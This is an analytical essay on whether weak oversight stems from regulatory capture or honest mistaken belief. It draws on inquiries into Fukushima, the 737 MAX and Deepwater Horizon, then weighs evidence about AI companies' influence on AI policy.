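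A government could start with a simpler experiment. If too many of its staff apply for a course on AI, it could allocate the places by lottery and compare the later recommendations of the winners and losers. This would improve on the first-come, first-served admissions that Ash and colleagues had to rely on. It could also randomly assign the winners to lecturers from AI companies or from universities. If those taught by the companies later recommended weaker rules, the government would know that the choice of lecturer affected their recommendations, but not whether the companies had intended this.

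## Disaster inquiries in nuclear power, aviation and offshore drilling

Nobody can run a randomised trial on how strictly to regulate a nuclear reactor, but governments usually hold an inquiry after a serious disaster. Some inquiries, like the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, can obtain files that researchers would otherwise never see. Files written before the disaster can show how large the regulator thought the risk was, what the industry had asked for and what the regulator then did.

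Inquiries differ in their powers. The Japanese parliament's commission on Fukushima could demand documents, and did so after the nuclear regulator failed to answer several requests. The House committee that investigated the Boeing 737 MAX went through about 600,000 pages of records, according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill never got subpoena power, because the Senate didn't pass the bill that would have granted it. In all three cases, investigators knew in hindsight which warning had come true, whereas the regulators had seen it among many that hadn't.

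### Fukushima and the "myth of safety"

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi power station and cut off power to its cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. The water reached about 14 or 15 metres. The reactor buildings stood 10 metres above sea level, and the owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared for a wave of about 6 metres.

The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), had been warned about the risk of a large tsunami. In 2002 a government research body estimated a 20% chance, over 30 years, of a large tsunami-causing earthquake somewhere along the trench off Japan's north-east coast, or about 6% for any one stretch of it. Evidence from later lawsuits shows that NISA asked TEPCO that August to calculate what such an earthquake would do at Fukushima. By one employee's account, TEPCO's staff resisted for about 40 minutes,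 and the agency gave way. TEPCO did the calculation in 2008 and got a wave of up to 15.7 metres. Its managers asked for more research instead of building defences, and NISA received the figure four days before the disaster.

NISA therefore had almost no time to act on the most alarming estimate, but it could have obtained an estimate years earlier if it had insisted. A 6% chance over 30 years is about 1 in 500 a year. A common international target for existing reactors is no more than one case of serious core damage in 10,000 years of operation. If an earthquake on that stretch would have wrecked the plant, NISA could safely have ignored the forecast only if it was about 95% sure the forecast was wrong. NISA didn't know how high the wave would be, but the calculation would have given an estimate.

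The parliament's commission, which reported in July 2012, found that TEPCO had fought new safety rules through the power companies' federation. The company feared that the rules would interrupt its operations and weaken its position in lawsuits. The commission's most damaging evidence was that in the early 1990s the Nuclear Safety Commission, which set Japan's safety guidelines, told companies that they needn't plan for a long, total loss of power at a plant, and then asked them to write the justification. An honest agency with few experts might well ask the industry for technical help, but it would normally ask before making its decision.

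The parliamentary commission on the Fukushima accident blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, and called the accident "manmade". But it also said that the regulators were reluctant to write new rules because they were so committed to the idea that nuclear plants were safe. Its chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, later published a memoir that has the Japanese phrase for regulatory capture as its title and a warning about groupthink as its subtitle.

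A separate inquiry appointed by the Cabinet interviewed 772 people and put much more weight on mistaken belief. The Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations' *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012) describes a "myth of safety", shared by the government and the power companies, that a severe accident could never happen in Japan. Plans for such accidents covered only failures that began inside a plant. The only established method for calculating the risk from outside events covered earthquakes, and nobody had applied a similar one to tsunamis. Researchers left ancient tsunamis out of their databases because the records were too poor to model. Officials in effect treated a danger they couldn't calculate as small.

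The Cabinet's committee considered the government's decisions on tsunami planning "reasonable to a certain extent" by the logic of public administration. It also thought NISA had too few people to keep up with foreign practice. The agency knew that Japan's guides needed revising in light of international standards, but mostly failed to revise them. This looks more like a lack of capacity than a false belief.

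The committee gives too little evidence that officials believed the "myth of safety". An agency that asks for a tsunami calculation can't fully believe that a severe accident is impossible. The myth was also convenient, because a company that improved a plant risked admitting to its neighbours and to a court that the plant had not been safe enough before. Some officials may have believed the myth, while others repeated it because it was useful.

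The Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026), a follow-up inquiry ten years after the accident, points to another kind of error. Under what it calls "homework style" regulation, the authority sets an assignment and treats a plant that passes as guaranteed to be safe. It contrasts this with the American approach, in which the regulator sets the objective of protecting residents and leaves the method to the operator. Conscientious inspectors who accepted no favours could still miss a danger that the assignment didn't cover.

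*Fukushima a disaster 'Made in Japan'* (World Nuclear News, 2012) took the parliamentary report to mean that Japanese culture was responsible for the accident. That idea came from the chairman's preface to the English version, and *Was the Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident "Made in Japan"?* (Ikeda, 2012) questioned it. Culture doesn't easily explain why the Onagawa plant shut down safely, even though it was closer to the earthquake and met a wave of about 13 metres. Its owner, Tohoku Electric, had built it almost 15 metres above the sea. Tohoku Electric was also a Japanese company and had the same regulator, NISA, as Fukushima's operator, TEPCO. NISA's weakness allowed TEPCO to do too little but didn't force it to.

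Japanese courts have since made the case against both the regulator and the company harder to prove. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that the state wasn't liable, because a sea wall designed for the predicted tsunami would probably not have stopped the real one. In March 2025 it upheld the acquittal of two former TEPCO executives, and that June the Tokyo High Court overturned an order for former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen. The judges in the 2025 cases doubted that the 2002 forecast was reliable enough to make the disaster foreseeable. That matters for the claim that officials were wrong on the evidence then available, but proving legal blame is a stricter test than showing that a regulator should have asked for a calculation. And if a sea wall would have failed, lax oversight may not have caused the meltdown, but the lax oversight still needs explaining.

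### The 737 MAX and the decision not to ground it

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). In both crashes a faulty sensor set off the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

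The FAA delegates much of its certification work to employees of the manufacturer. About 1,500 people at Boeing had this role, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them. The arrangement gives the agency expertise that it couldn't easily afford, but the delegates depend on Boeing for their salaries. In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39% of the delegates who answered said they had seen potential undue pressure.

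Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from older 737s to the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million a plane if such training proved necessary. Boeing therefore had a strong reason to make the MCAS software look minor. It first described MCAS as acting only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It later extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail by as much as 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. Some FAA engineers learned of the change, but the FAA group that decided on pilot training did not, and agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived that group.

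The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blamed the 737 MAX crashes on faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Its clearest allegation of capture is that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", which Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020) also highlights. This is evidence that the company acted and that policy moved in its favour. But the examples concerned rudder cable protection on the MAX and lightning protection on another Boeing model, so they show how the agency treated Boeing in general, not why it missed MCAS. On MCAS, much of the evidence suggests that Boeing kept important facts from the people who needed them.

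After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the FAA told pilots how to respond if the plane's flight-control software activated by mistake. In December 2018, according to the House Transportation Committee, the agency's analysts estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the fault. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, and the second crash came three months after the estimate.

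The FAA's estimate of 15 crashes covered thousands of planes over several decades, so its inaction is weaker evidence of corruption than it looks. The agency expected a fix within months, while only about 350 planes were flying. If the full fleet is 4,800 planes and each flies for 30 years, 15 crashes come to one in every 9,600 plane-years. With 350 planes flying for half a year, or 175 plane-years, the chance of another crash before the fix would be about 1.8%.

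That is still high. If each plane flies 3,500 hours a year, it is about 3 crashes per 100 million hours, roughly 30 times the FAA's limit of one per billion hours for any single catastrophic failure when it certifies a large airliner. But an official who saw a 1.8% risk, and thought the warning to pilots had reduced it further, could have made this decision without wanting to please Boeing.

The estimate, which assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly, was probably much too low. When the first plane crashed, Boeing had delivered fewer than 300 and the oldest had been in service for under 18 months, so there had been one crash in fewer than 450 plane-years. At that rate, the chance of another within six months would have been about 32%. One crash is a poor basis for a rate, especially since the FAA did the analysis only because a plane had crashed. But the crash should have made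 the agency doubt its assumption about the crews.

Boeing had reason to doubt that pilots would respond quickly enough if MCAS misfired. In a 2012 simulator test of such a failure, one of its own pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond and judged the result "catastrophic". Several of the FAA's delegates at Boeing knew of the test, but none of them told the agency. Boeing was therefore partly responsible for the FAA's error about pilots. This would be capture through a false belief if Boeing's managers withheld the result to avoid stricter requirements, but a failure of communication if the result never got beyond the engineers who ran the test. According to AirInsight's summary of the House report, Boeing inadequately addressed or simply dismissed internal safety concerns about MCAS, which is consistent with either explanation.

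Foreign regulators also left the plane in service after the first crash, although they had no duty to protect Boeing. They relied heavily on the FAA and hadn't seen its analysis, so their agreement is only modest evidence that the FAA's decision was honest. The FAA's conduct after the second crash is more suspicious. China grounded the plane on 11 March 2019, and most other major regulators followed. On 12 March, Boeing's chief executive phoned President Trump to assure him that the plane was safe, and that evening the FAA said it had no basis for a grounding. The FAA grounded the fleet the next day, citing new satellite data. Boeing tried to influence the decision, but it delayed the grounding by a day or two at most.

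Other reviews differed mainly over delegation. In late 2019 an international panel convened by the FAA found that the agency's staff knew too little about MCAS and that Boeing's delegates showed signs of undue pressure. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system worked and that the FAA should keep it. In 2021 the Transportation Department's inspector general added that MCAS had attracted little scrutiny because Boeing had presented it as a modification of an existing system. The criminal case against Boeing ended without a trial in November 2025, when a judge dismissed the fraud charge at the government's request, though he said he didn't think the dismissal was in the public interest.

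### Deepwater Horizon and the agency that politicians wanted

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil leaked into the Gulf of Mexico. The Minerals Management Service (MMS) leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and regulated drilling safety. A month after the explosion, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar broke up the agency, saying that these missions conflicted, as The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) describes.

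Critics with very different politics agreed that the industry had captured the Minerals Management Service (MMS). Downsizing Government's *MMS Captured by Industry* (2010), from a libertarian think tank, cited reports that officials saw themselves as the industry's "partners" and that companies often wrote the regulations. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *BP and Other Companies Exploited a Regulatory Agency* (2017) said much the same. Honigsberg (2011), in *Conflict of Interest That Led to the Gulf Oil Disaster*, traced the problem to 1982, when the government put revenue collection and safety in one agency. TIME's *The Minerals Management Service* quoted a district manager in Lake Charles, Louisiana, who explained why his inspectors accepted gifts by saying that they and the oil workers "skeet shoot together".

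Some of this evidence is weaker than it sounds. An opinion article in HuffPost stated as fact a confidential source's claim that company employees filled in inspection forms in pencil for MMS inspectors to trace over in pen. The inspector general's staff checked 556 files and couldn't establish that anyone had falsified a form. The same investigation did find that an inspector had examined a company's platforms four times while negotiating a job with it, and had reported no violations. But the investigation concerned the MMS office in Lake Charles, which wasn't the office that approved BP's well.

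The political scientist Christopher Carrigan has made the fullest case against the capture diagnosis. Carpenter and Moss placed his chapter, *Captured by Disaster?* (2014), in the part of their book on misdiagnosing capture. He argues that MMS emphasised production because politicians and the public wanted it to. In *Reform in Real Time*, Carrigan counts the congressional hearings at which agency staff testified. From 1982 to 1995, 22 of 77 hearings dealt substantially with regulation. From 1996 to 2009, only one of 41 did, and it was mainly about drilling on land. Congress meanwhile waived royalties to encourage deep-water drilling, and Presidents Bush and Obama both moved to open more of the seabed. In Gallup polls, Americans favoured protecting the environment over economic growth by almost four to one in 1990, but by early 2010 growth was ahead by 15 percentage points.

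Experience also seemed to show that offshore drilling was safe. In the 35 years before 2010, offshore operations in federal waters had spilled about 121,000 barrels, less than a fortieth of what leaked after the Deepwater Horizon explosion that year. Less than three weeks before the explosion, President Obama said that oil rigs "generally don't cause spills". That was a reasonable reading of the record, but the record was a poor guide to the risks in deep water, where companies were using newer and more complicated methods.

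The best-known scandal at MMS had little to do with safety. In 2008 the inspector general reported on a unit of roughly 50 people that accepted royalties in the form of oil and gas. Nine of the 19 accused employees had taken gifts from the industry, and two had sexual relationships with industry contacts. The unit belonged to the revenue division, which the agency had deliberately based in Colorado, far from the staff who oversaw drilling in the Gulf. Carrigan therefore doubts that separating revenue from safety changed much. Safety was more closely connected to leasing, and according to a GW Regulatory Studies Center review of his later book, he found more potential there for officials to neglect safety to promote drilling.

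He has good evidence of what politicians wanted, but it doesn't show why. Oil companies supported the push for production, and if their lobbying helped create it, the capture happened in Congress instead of at the agency. People can also want more drilling without wanting less safety, and Gallup didn't ask whether companies should have to test their equipment.

The case against MMS is strongest on blowout preventers. A 2004 study for the agency found that only 3 of 14 new rigs had blowout preventers that could cut the drill pipe at the rig's greatest rated depth. An MMS rule required companies to prove that theirs could cut the pipe they were using, but the engineer who approved BP's application testified in 2010 that he had never asked BP for the proof. No politician had told him not to ask. But his omission doesn't establish that he was helping BP, because an overworked engineer might forget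 to ask or assume that a well-known company had checked.

Carrigan notes that MMS and the American Petroleum Institute had worked on safety management plans since the early 1990s, but the agency made the plans compulsory only after the spill. When the agency proposed a mandatory rule in 2009, BP wrote that it did not support "extensive, prescriptive regulations". BP's opposition and the long delay are consistent with corrosive capture. However, the agency had proposed the rule against the industry's wishes and had not withdrawn it when the rig exploded.

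Political pressure for drilling soon returned after the Deepwater Horizon spill. In a March 2011 Gallup poll, people who prioritized economic growth over the environment outnumbered those who prioritized the environment by 18 percentage points, a wider gap than before the spill. In July 2025, Congress passed a law that requires 30 more oil and gas lease sales in the Gulf.

### When a regulator's estimate contradicts its decision

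The most useful document in these files is a regulator's own estimate of a risk, written before the decision it should have affected. It shows what officials knew without relying on their later excuses. The FAA's analysis is the best example. NISA and MMS left only rougher equivalents.

| | Fukushima | 737 MAX | Deepwater Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the regulator had | 2002 earthquake forecast | Estimate of 15 crashes without a fix | 2004 study of blowout preventers |
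| What the industry wanted | No new rules on blackouts | No simulator training | Voluntary safety plans |
| What the regulator did | Dropped its request for a calculation | Warned pilots and kept the fleet flying | Approved a well without the required proof |
| Best evidence of capture | Companies wrote the regulator's reasons | Managers overruled experts for Boeing | Inspector negotiated a job with a company he inspected |
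| What is missing | Proof that officials doubted the "myth of safety" | Proof that Boeing, not a belief about pilots, kept it flying | A link between favours and this well |

Such an estimate can rule out simple ignorance only if the decision-makers had read it. It can't by itself show capture, because they may have expected a fix, accepted the risk for some benefit, or distrusted the figure. Carpenter and Moss's standard also requires evidence that the industry acted to produce the decision.

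The document's strength as evidence of capture depends on whether its risk estimate covers the same period as the decision. Suppose an agency's analysts find that a product would be unacceptably dangerous over 30 years, but a repair is coming soon. If captured officials would leave it in use in 90% of such cases and honest ones in 60%, that decision is 1.5 times as likely if officials are captured. Now suppose the analysts find that the product is also unacceptably dangerous during the wait for the repair. If captured officials would still leave it in use 90% of the time but honest ones only 10%, the decision is 9 times as likely if officials are captured. An observer who began with a 50% probability of capture would raise it to 60% in the first case and 90% in the second. These percentages are invented, but they show why reading the 15-crash estimate as a forecast for the next few months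 makes the evidence look much stronger than it is.

### Studying only the failures

Inquiries examine agencies after a disaster, so they can't show how common the same behaviour is elsewhere. If equally thorough investigators would find cosy relations with industry at 80% of agencies that have never had a disaster, they would find them at all three of three such agencies chosen at random about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 51%). Finding them at NISA, the FAA and MMS would then be weak evidence that they caused the accidents. MMS had the same structure during most of the years when offshore operations spilled very little oil. In *Structured to Fail?* (2017), Carrigan challenges the claim that competing missions explain the Gulf spill, Fukushima and the housing crisis.

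Witnesses also have reasons to prefer one explanation. A regulator that missed a danger looks better if the company deceived it, and a company facing lawsuits looks better if the regulator approved everything it did. The FAA, for example, benefits if people believe Boeing hid MCAS from it. That account is well supported, since Boeing admitted much of it, but a regulator would tend to repeat it even if its own staff had ignored what the company told them.

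The people who commission a report may also influence its conclusions. The Cabinet's committee on Fukushima was gentler on the government than parliament's commission was. The transportation secretary's committee defended the FAA's system of delegation. The House report, which Democratic staff produced according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*, condemned the oversight of an agency in a Republican administration. The president's commission on the Gulf spill named "failure of industry management" as the "clear root cause". But the panel that the FAA convened criticised the FAA, and so did a Senate report by Republican staff in December 2020. Legislatures' reports may also be harsher because legislatures can often demand documents that other inquiries can't.

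Politicians can use blame before an inquiry has found anything. Salazar broke up MMS while oil was still flowing and months before the presidential commission reported. Carrigan considers this largely symbolic because it changed little about how the staff worked together. Newspaper coverage of offshore drilling rose tenfold between March and May 2010 and had mostly subsided by August. A reorganisation could be announced within that period, but the final drilling safety rule took until 2012.

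Comparing many ordinary decisions would correct for much of this. The FAA also analyses the risks of other aircraft, including Airbus models, and nearly all of those planes keep flying without a disaster. A researcher with ten years of these analyses could compare how quickly the agency acted at the same level of estimated risk. If it consistently gave Boeing more time than Airbus, favouritism would explain the leniency after the first 737 MAX crash much better than a mistaken belief about pilots would. If it gave both the same time, that leniency was probably the agency's normal practice.

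## What insiders and critics say about influence on AI policy

No inquiry like those into Fukushima or the 737 MAX has examined AI oversight, so much of the evidence comes from people who work in or around AI policy. They know about dinners and private meetings that leave no public record. Many of them also want a particular policy, and some accuse each other of capture.

### Interviews with experts

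For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 expert interviews in January and February 2024 about the industry's influence on American AI policy. They found the experts through published lists, Google searches and personal referrals. Most were academics or worked for think tanks and advocacy groups, and two had experience as congressional staff. The researchers invited people with a range of political views but nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time.

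The interviewer showed the experts a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked whether anything was missing and which mattered most for AI. Agenda-setting, or influence over which problems and solutions officials discuss, came up in 15 interviews. Advocacy, such as private meetings, came up in 13, and academic capture, in which companies influence the researchers officials rely on, came up in 10. Information management, which means withholding facts or releasing them selectively, came up in nine. The high status of technology executives and engineers (a form of cultural capture) came up in seven, as did influence over the media. Donations and gifts came up as an important channel at the time in only four.

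As examples of agenda-setting, the experts said that companies regularly told policymakers that regulation would make America lose an "AI arms race" with China, and offered their own safety policies as a model for the law. A former congressional staffer said that companies preferred to argue about technical details, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

Most of these methods change what officials believe or pay attention to, so they can produce weak rules even if every official is sincere. The same staffer pointed out that a company doesn't need to pay anyone to change their mind, because it can support people who already agree with it.

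Most of the experts did not think American AI policy was captured, which is important context for the figure of 15 out of 17. Wei and colleagues also caution against concluding that it was. Most of the experts worried that industry influence might lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors.

The interviews can't show how often mistaken belief caused weak oversight. Fifteen experts might name agenda-setting whether it determined half of all AI policies or one in fifty. The table they were shown listed only channels of industry influence, so it left out honest error. Wei and colleagues also define capture more loosely than Carpenter and Moss do, as a policy against the public interest that results from industry influence, without requiring intent. If a company sincerely believed its product was safe and persuaded an official of this, the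 result could count as capture under their definition. A mistake that an official made without industry influence would fall outside the study.

In one interview, however, grantmakers at a technology foundation gave a different explanation. They said companies had sometimes broken rules for ten years because enforcers "didn't understand what was happening" and lacked the capacity to act. Their example was Facebook, which had let advertisers target housing ads by race.

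The experts also disagreed about what would serve the public interest, and suggested 14 different goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven.

### News articles as evidence of capture

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, searched 100 news articles for 27 mechanisms of capture, from bribery and lobbying to the sponsorship of conferences. They drew 25 of the articles at random from a pool of 100 that experts had collected, mostly by sharing news in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters stories from around the time of the negotiations on the European Union's AI Act and three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025. They chose these by searching for news on AI policy, filtering the headlines for words such as "openai", "musk" and "regulat", and sampling from the relevant stories.

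They found 249 instances of the 27 mechanisms, in all but 11 of the articles. The two sets of articles gave very different results.

| | Forum articles (25) | Reuters articles (75) |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms per article | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Articles with no mechanism | 0% | 15% |
| Lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Revolving door | 24% | 5% |
| Claim that regulation stifles innovation | 24% | 13% |
| Complaints about red tape | 28% | 11% |

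The experts had deliberately collected articles about regulation and the industry's influence on public debate, so it isn't surprising that every forum article contained a mechanism. The Reuters figures don't measure how common lobbying is either, because routine meetings between lobbyists and officials seldom make the news, and a story about a summit may omit the lobbying that preceded it.

Two researchers coded each article separately. They chose the same set of mechanisms for 21 articles, at least one of the same mechanisms for another 44, and entirely different ones for 35. They then discussed their disagreements and dropped any label that one of them still thought lacked evidence. Exact agreement is difficult with 27 mechanisms to choose from, so the small number of exact matches is less worrying than the 35 articles with no overlap. Some disagreements were oversights, but others came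 from different readings of the same evidence.

The coding scheme has no category for honest mistakes, which is a more serious problem for separating capture from error. One of the 27 mechanisms, "Government adopting industry framing", covers officials who repeat positions that industry favours and ignore or play down the alternatives. An official who had always believed that AI rules would damage the economy could fall into this category even if he had never met a lobbyist. Birhane and colleagues also treat the claim that lawmakers misunderstand technology as a story that companies tell to justify capture. Companies have an obvious reason to say this, but it may also be true, in which case an article about officials' ignorance would be counted as evidence of the industry's power.

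One of the most common mechanisms on the list, "disregard existing laws", isn't necessarily capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard. A company that breaks copyright or privacy law may deserve punishment, but it hasn't redirected regulation unless it also gets the law changed or persuades officials not to enforce it.

Birhane and colleagues say that they don't measure how much capture occurs and that their results can't show whether the mechanisms affected regulation, so it is hard to see how their counts support the conclusion that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency. Their list of mechanisms is more useful as a set of things to investigate. A study comparing capture with mistaken beliefs would start with a sample of government decisions, including strict ones, and look for evidence of both explanations in each case.

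### Safety work as a way to avoid rules

Critics of the AI industry most often accuse it of corrosive capture. In one version of this accusation, Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies can use safety practices to steer governments away from binding rules. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a policy that commits them to extra precautions if tests show that a model has reached a certain level of capability, and the companies choose the tests and thresholds. A government that sees such a policy already in place may endorse it instead of writing its own rules.

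Yew and Judge quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who responded to California's SB 1047 in 2024 by calling the "nascency" of testing a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had told the American government in 2023 that it should concentrate on developing these immature tests. So companies were presenting their tests as rigorous enough to guide their own decisions but too immature to base a law on. These positions are largely compatible, since a company can change its own policy much faster than a legislature can amend a statute, but they also suit the companies well.

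Their clearest example of a company getting what it asked for comes from Europe. In 2021 Google asked the EU to exempt open-source software from the AI Act, arguing that it was critical to innovation. The final law exempts open-source AI systems, except high-risk systems and a few other categories. Google also said that privacy technology would make it impossible for some systems to comply with the Act's data requirements, and wanted the technology to take priority, but the final Act contains no explicit exemption for it. These outcomes at most suggest that Google had influence, and it wasn't the only party that wanted the open-source exemption.

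The accusation of capture doesn't meet all three of Carpenter and Moss's requirements. Yew and Judge don't defend a full standard of the public interest, though one could argue that voluntary commitments are worse than binding ones because a company can abandon them. The open-source exemption moved policy in the industry's direction, but a critic would still have to show that this shift harmed the public and that companies caused an appreciable part of it.

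The evidence is weakest on intent. Yew and Judge describe an "ulterior function" of safety technology, but they don't claim that the technology fails to protect people or that companies are insincere about it. A practice can delay regulation even if the engineers who developed it cared only about safety. Inferring the companies' intentions from that effect would repeat the mistake in Stigler's shortcut. Internal messages showing that managers had timed a safety policy to head off a bill would be much better evidence.

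Companies' behavior as the tests improve could provide some evidence. A company that opposed binding rules only because the tests were immature should support such rules once the tests are good enough. Amodei's September 2026 call for mandatory regulation and third-party audits fits what a sincere company would do. But Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private, so a public statement doesn't prove sincerity.

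### The accusation against Anthropic

David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, makes nearly the opposite accusation. In October 2025 he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

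This is an accusation of entry-barrier capture, and Sacks later made it more specific. In a March 2026 podcast quoted in MRC Free Speech America's *David Sacks Calls Out Anthropic's Regulatory Plot* (2026), he said Anthropic wanted a "permissioning regime" in which companies would need Washington's approval to release new models or sell AI chips anywhere in the world. By August he was comparing Amodei's plans to a DMV, the American office that issues driving licences.

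Amodei replied that people in Silicon Valley tend to assume all regulation leads to capture, while people elsewhere see regulation as a limit on corporate power. He said both views are too simple. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) also quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier companies, a claim anyone can check by reading the proposals.

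The most important detail to check is which companies a rule covers. In a hypothetical case, complying with a safety rule costs $5 million a year. This is 0.01% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but 25% for a startup that earns $20 million. If the rule applies to everyone, it could easily protect the large company from competition. If it exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, the startup pays nothing, but the rule might still burden a medium-sized rival or a startup that builds its products on a larger company's model.

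Two of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that AI developers were trying to keep out competitors. One said that the companies' products weren't yet commercially successful. The other thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when training a model cost a billion dollars. Both points were reasonable in early 2024, but the first would become less convincing once the companies had large revenues to protect.

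The second now looks weaker too. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI in blind tests of one kind of programming, at roughly 40% lower cost. Moonshot also planned to release the model's weights, the numbers that let other people run and modify the model. A rule against releasing weights could remove a serious competitor while barely affecting companies that keep their weights secret. Those companies could gain from such a rule, but this doesn't show that any of them has sought one for that reason.

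Rules can also favour a large company without explicitly keeping competitors out. The former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a big developer might want the law to require what it already does, so that only its competitors have to spend more. Sacks' accusation would become more plausible if Anthropic consistently supported rules that matched its existing practice and opposed any that went further. Sincere concern would better explain support for rules that forced the company to delay its own models or pay for tests it doesn't currently run.

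Sacks' accusation meets less of Carpenter and Moss's standard than the accusation about safety work does. He identifies a harm to the public, damage to startups, but a measure of the public interest would also have to count any harm that the rules prevent. He says Anthropic wants a "permissioning regime", which doesn't show that policy has already shifted. He also allowed in the same podcast that Anthropic might have ideological reasons rather than a desire to shut out future competitors, in which case the intent that the definition requires is missing.

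Even if Sacks were completely right, that would explain why some rules might be too strict, but not why oversight of the same companies might be too weak.

Some critics extend this accusation to philanthropists who fund AI safety work. But Carpenter and Moss define capture in terms of the regulated industry, which doesn't include a charity that develops no AI models. The charity's funding would therefore be evidence of capture only if developers were behind it. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that groups outside the industry can also influence policy, but excluded them from their study.

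Businesses other than AI companies might also want strict AI rules. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator partly because lawyers, doctors, universities and media companies could all lose income to AI and would have reason to influence the regulator.

An accusation of capture can be a way to lobby. *Reverse regulatory capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the phrase for cases where an industry complains of capture to defeat a regulation. Wei and colleagues also question the sincerity of companies whose accusations serve their interests, and they cite a study of how talk of capture helped legitimise the deregulation of Boston's ride-for-hire industry. But an accuser with something to gain can still be right. Sacks' investments in technology and Anthropic's interest in denying his claims are both reasons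 to check those claims carefully.

### Governments that lack expertise

A third group thinks the main problem is that governments know too little about AI. Vivek Chilukuri, a think tank expert, has said that officials often don't know which questions to ask. In the debate that Chalfant collected, he warned that rules written without technical knowledge could "actively cause harm". He wants governments to regulate AI urgently and thinks they need the industry's help to do it well. He also blames campaign money and the revolving door for destroying the trust that such cooperation requires.

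Nathan Leamer of the pro-industry group Build American AI made a similar argument in the same debate. He called it a "dangerous fantasy" to regulate AI while keeping its developers at a distance, though he also wanted academics, government and voters to take part. Leamer's group has an interest in giving companies a large role, but Chilukuri, who calls for urgent regulation, reaches much the same conclusion.

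*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how officials' ignorance could lead to capture even if they start with no mistaken beliefs. Policymakers who know that they can't judge a model's safety ask for advice from people with the knowledge, who in AI are mainly large companies with an interest in the answer. The officials may then adopt a false belief, which would be capture if the companies knowingly misled them.

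If ignorance is the main cause of weak oversight, giving officials technical staff should help. The former staffer told Wei and colleagues that congressional offices with more technical expertise were sometimes less likely to support the most extreme regulations. The experts may have recognized that these were bad ideas. They may also have brought the industry's outlook with them, since companies fund some technical positions in government. Comparing the advice of industry-funded staff with that of equally qualified staff on government salaries would help distinguish between these explanations.

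Other writers think that officials hold a specific but false theory. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that since 2022 many policymakers have accepted the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that removing safety oversight will make a country more secure by helping it dominate AI. Abiri thinks this is wrong because security requires stronger regulation. To meet the standard for mistaken belief, he would need evidence that particular officials held this theory, had good reason to doubt it and acted on it. An official who held it before meeting any lobbyists would be good evidence for his account. But because the theory closely resembles the "arms race" argument that companies make to policymakers, an official who first heard it from a company might be evidence of capture.

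### Asking officials what they believe

Surveys could test some of these claims, but few researchers have surveyed American officials about AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), based on surveys from 2022 and 2023, identifies only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions about AI. In that earlier study, Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 690 local officials about uses such as self-driving vehicles and automated surgery, and found that approval varied widely by use. Local officials have little power over frontier developers, and their views on self-driving cars are almost no evidence of whether they expect an AI catastrophe.

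A more useful survey would ask federal officials and legislators to estimate the chance of specific harms. Keeping their names secret would give them less reason to repeat their public positions, and researchers could compare their answers with those of AI experts. In the largest recent survey of AI researchers that the 2025 paper describes, respondents gave non-negligible probabilities to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. An official who saw no chance of an extremely bad outcome would therefore disagree with many specialists, though this alone wouldn't prove the official wrong.

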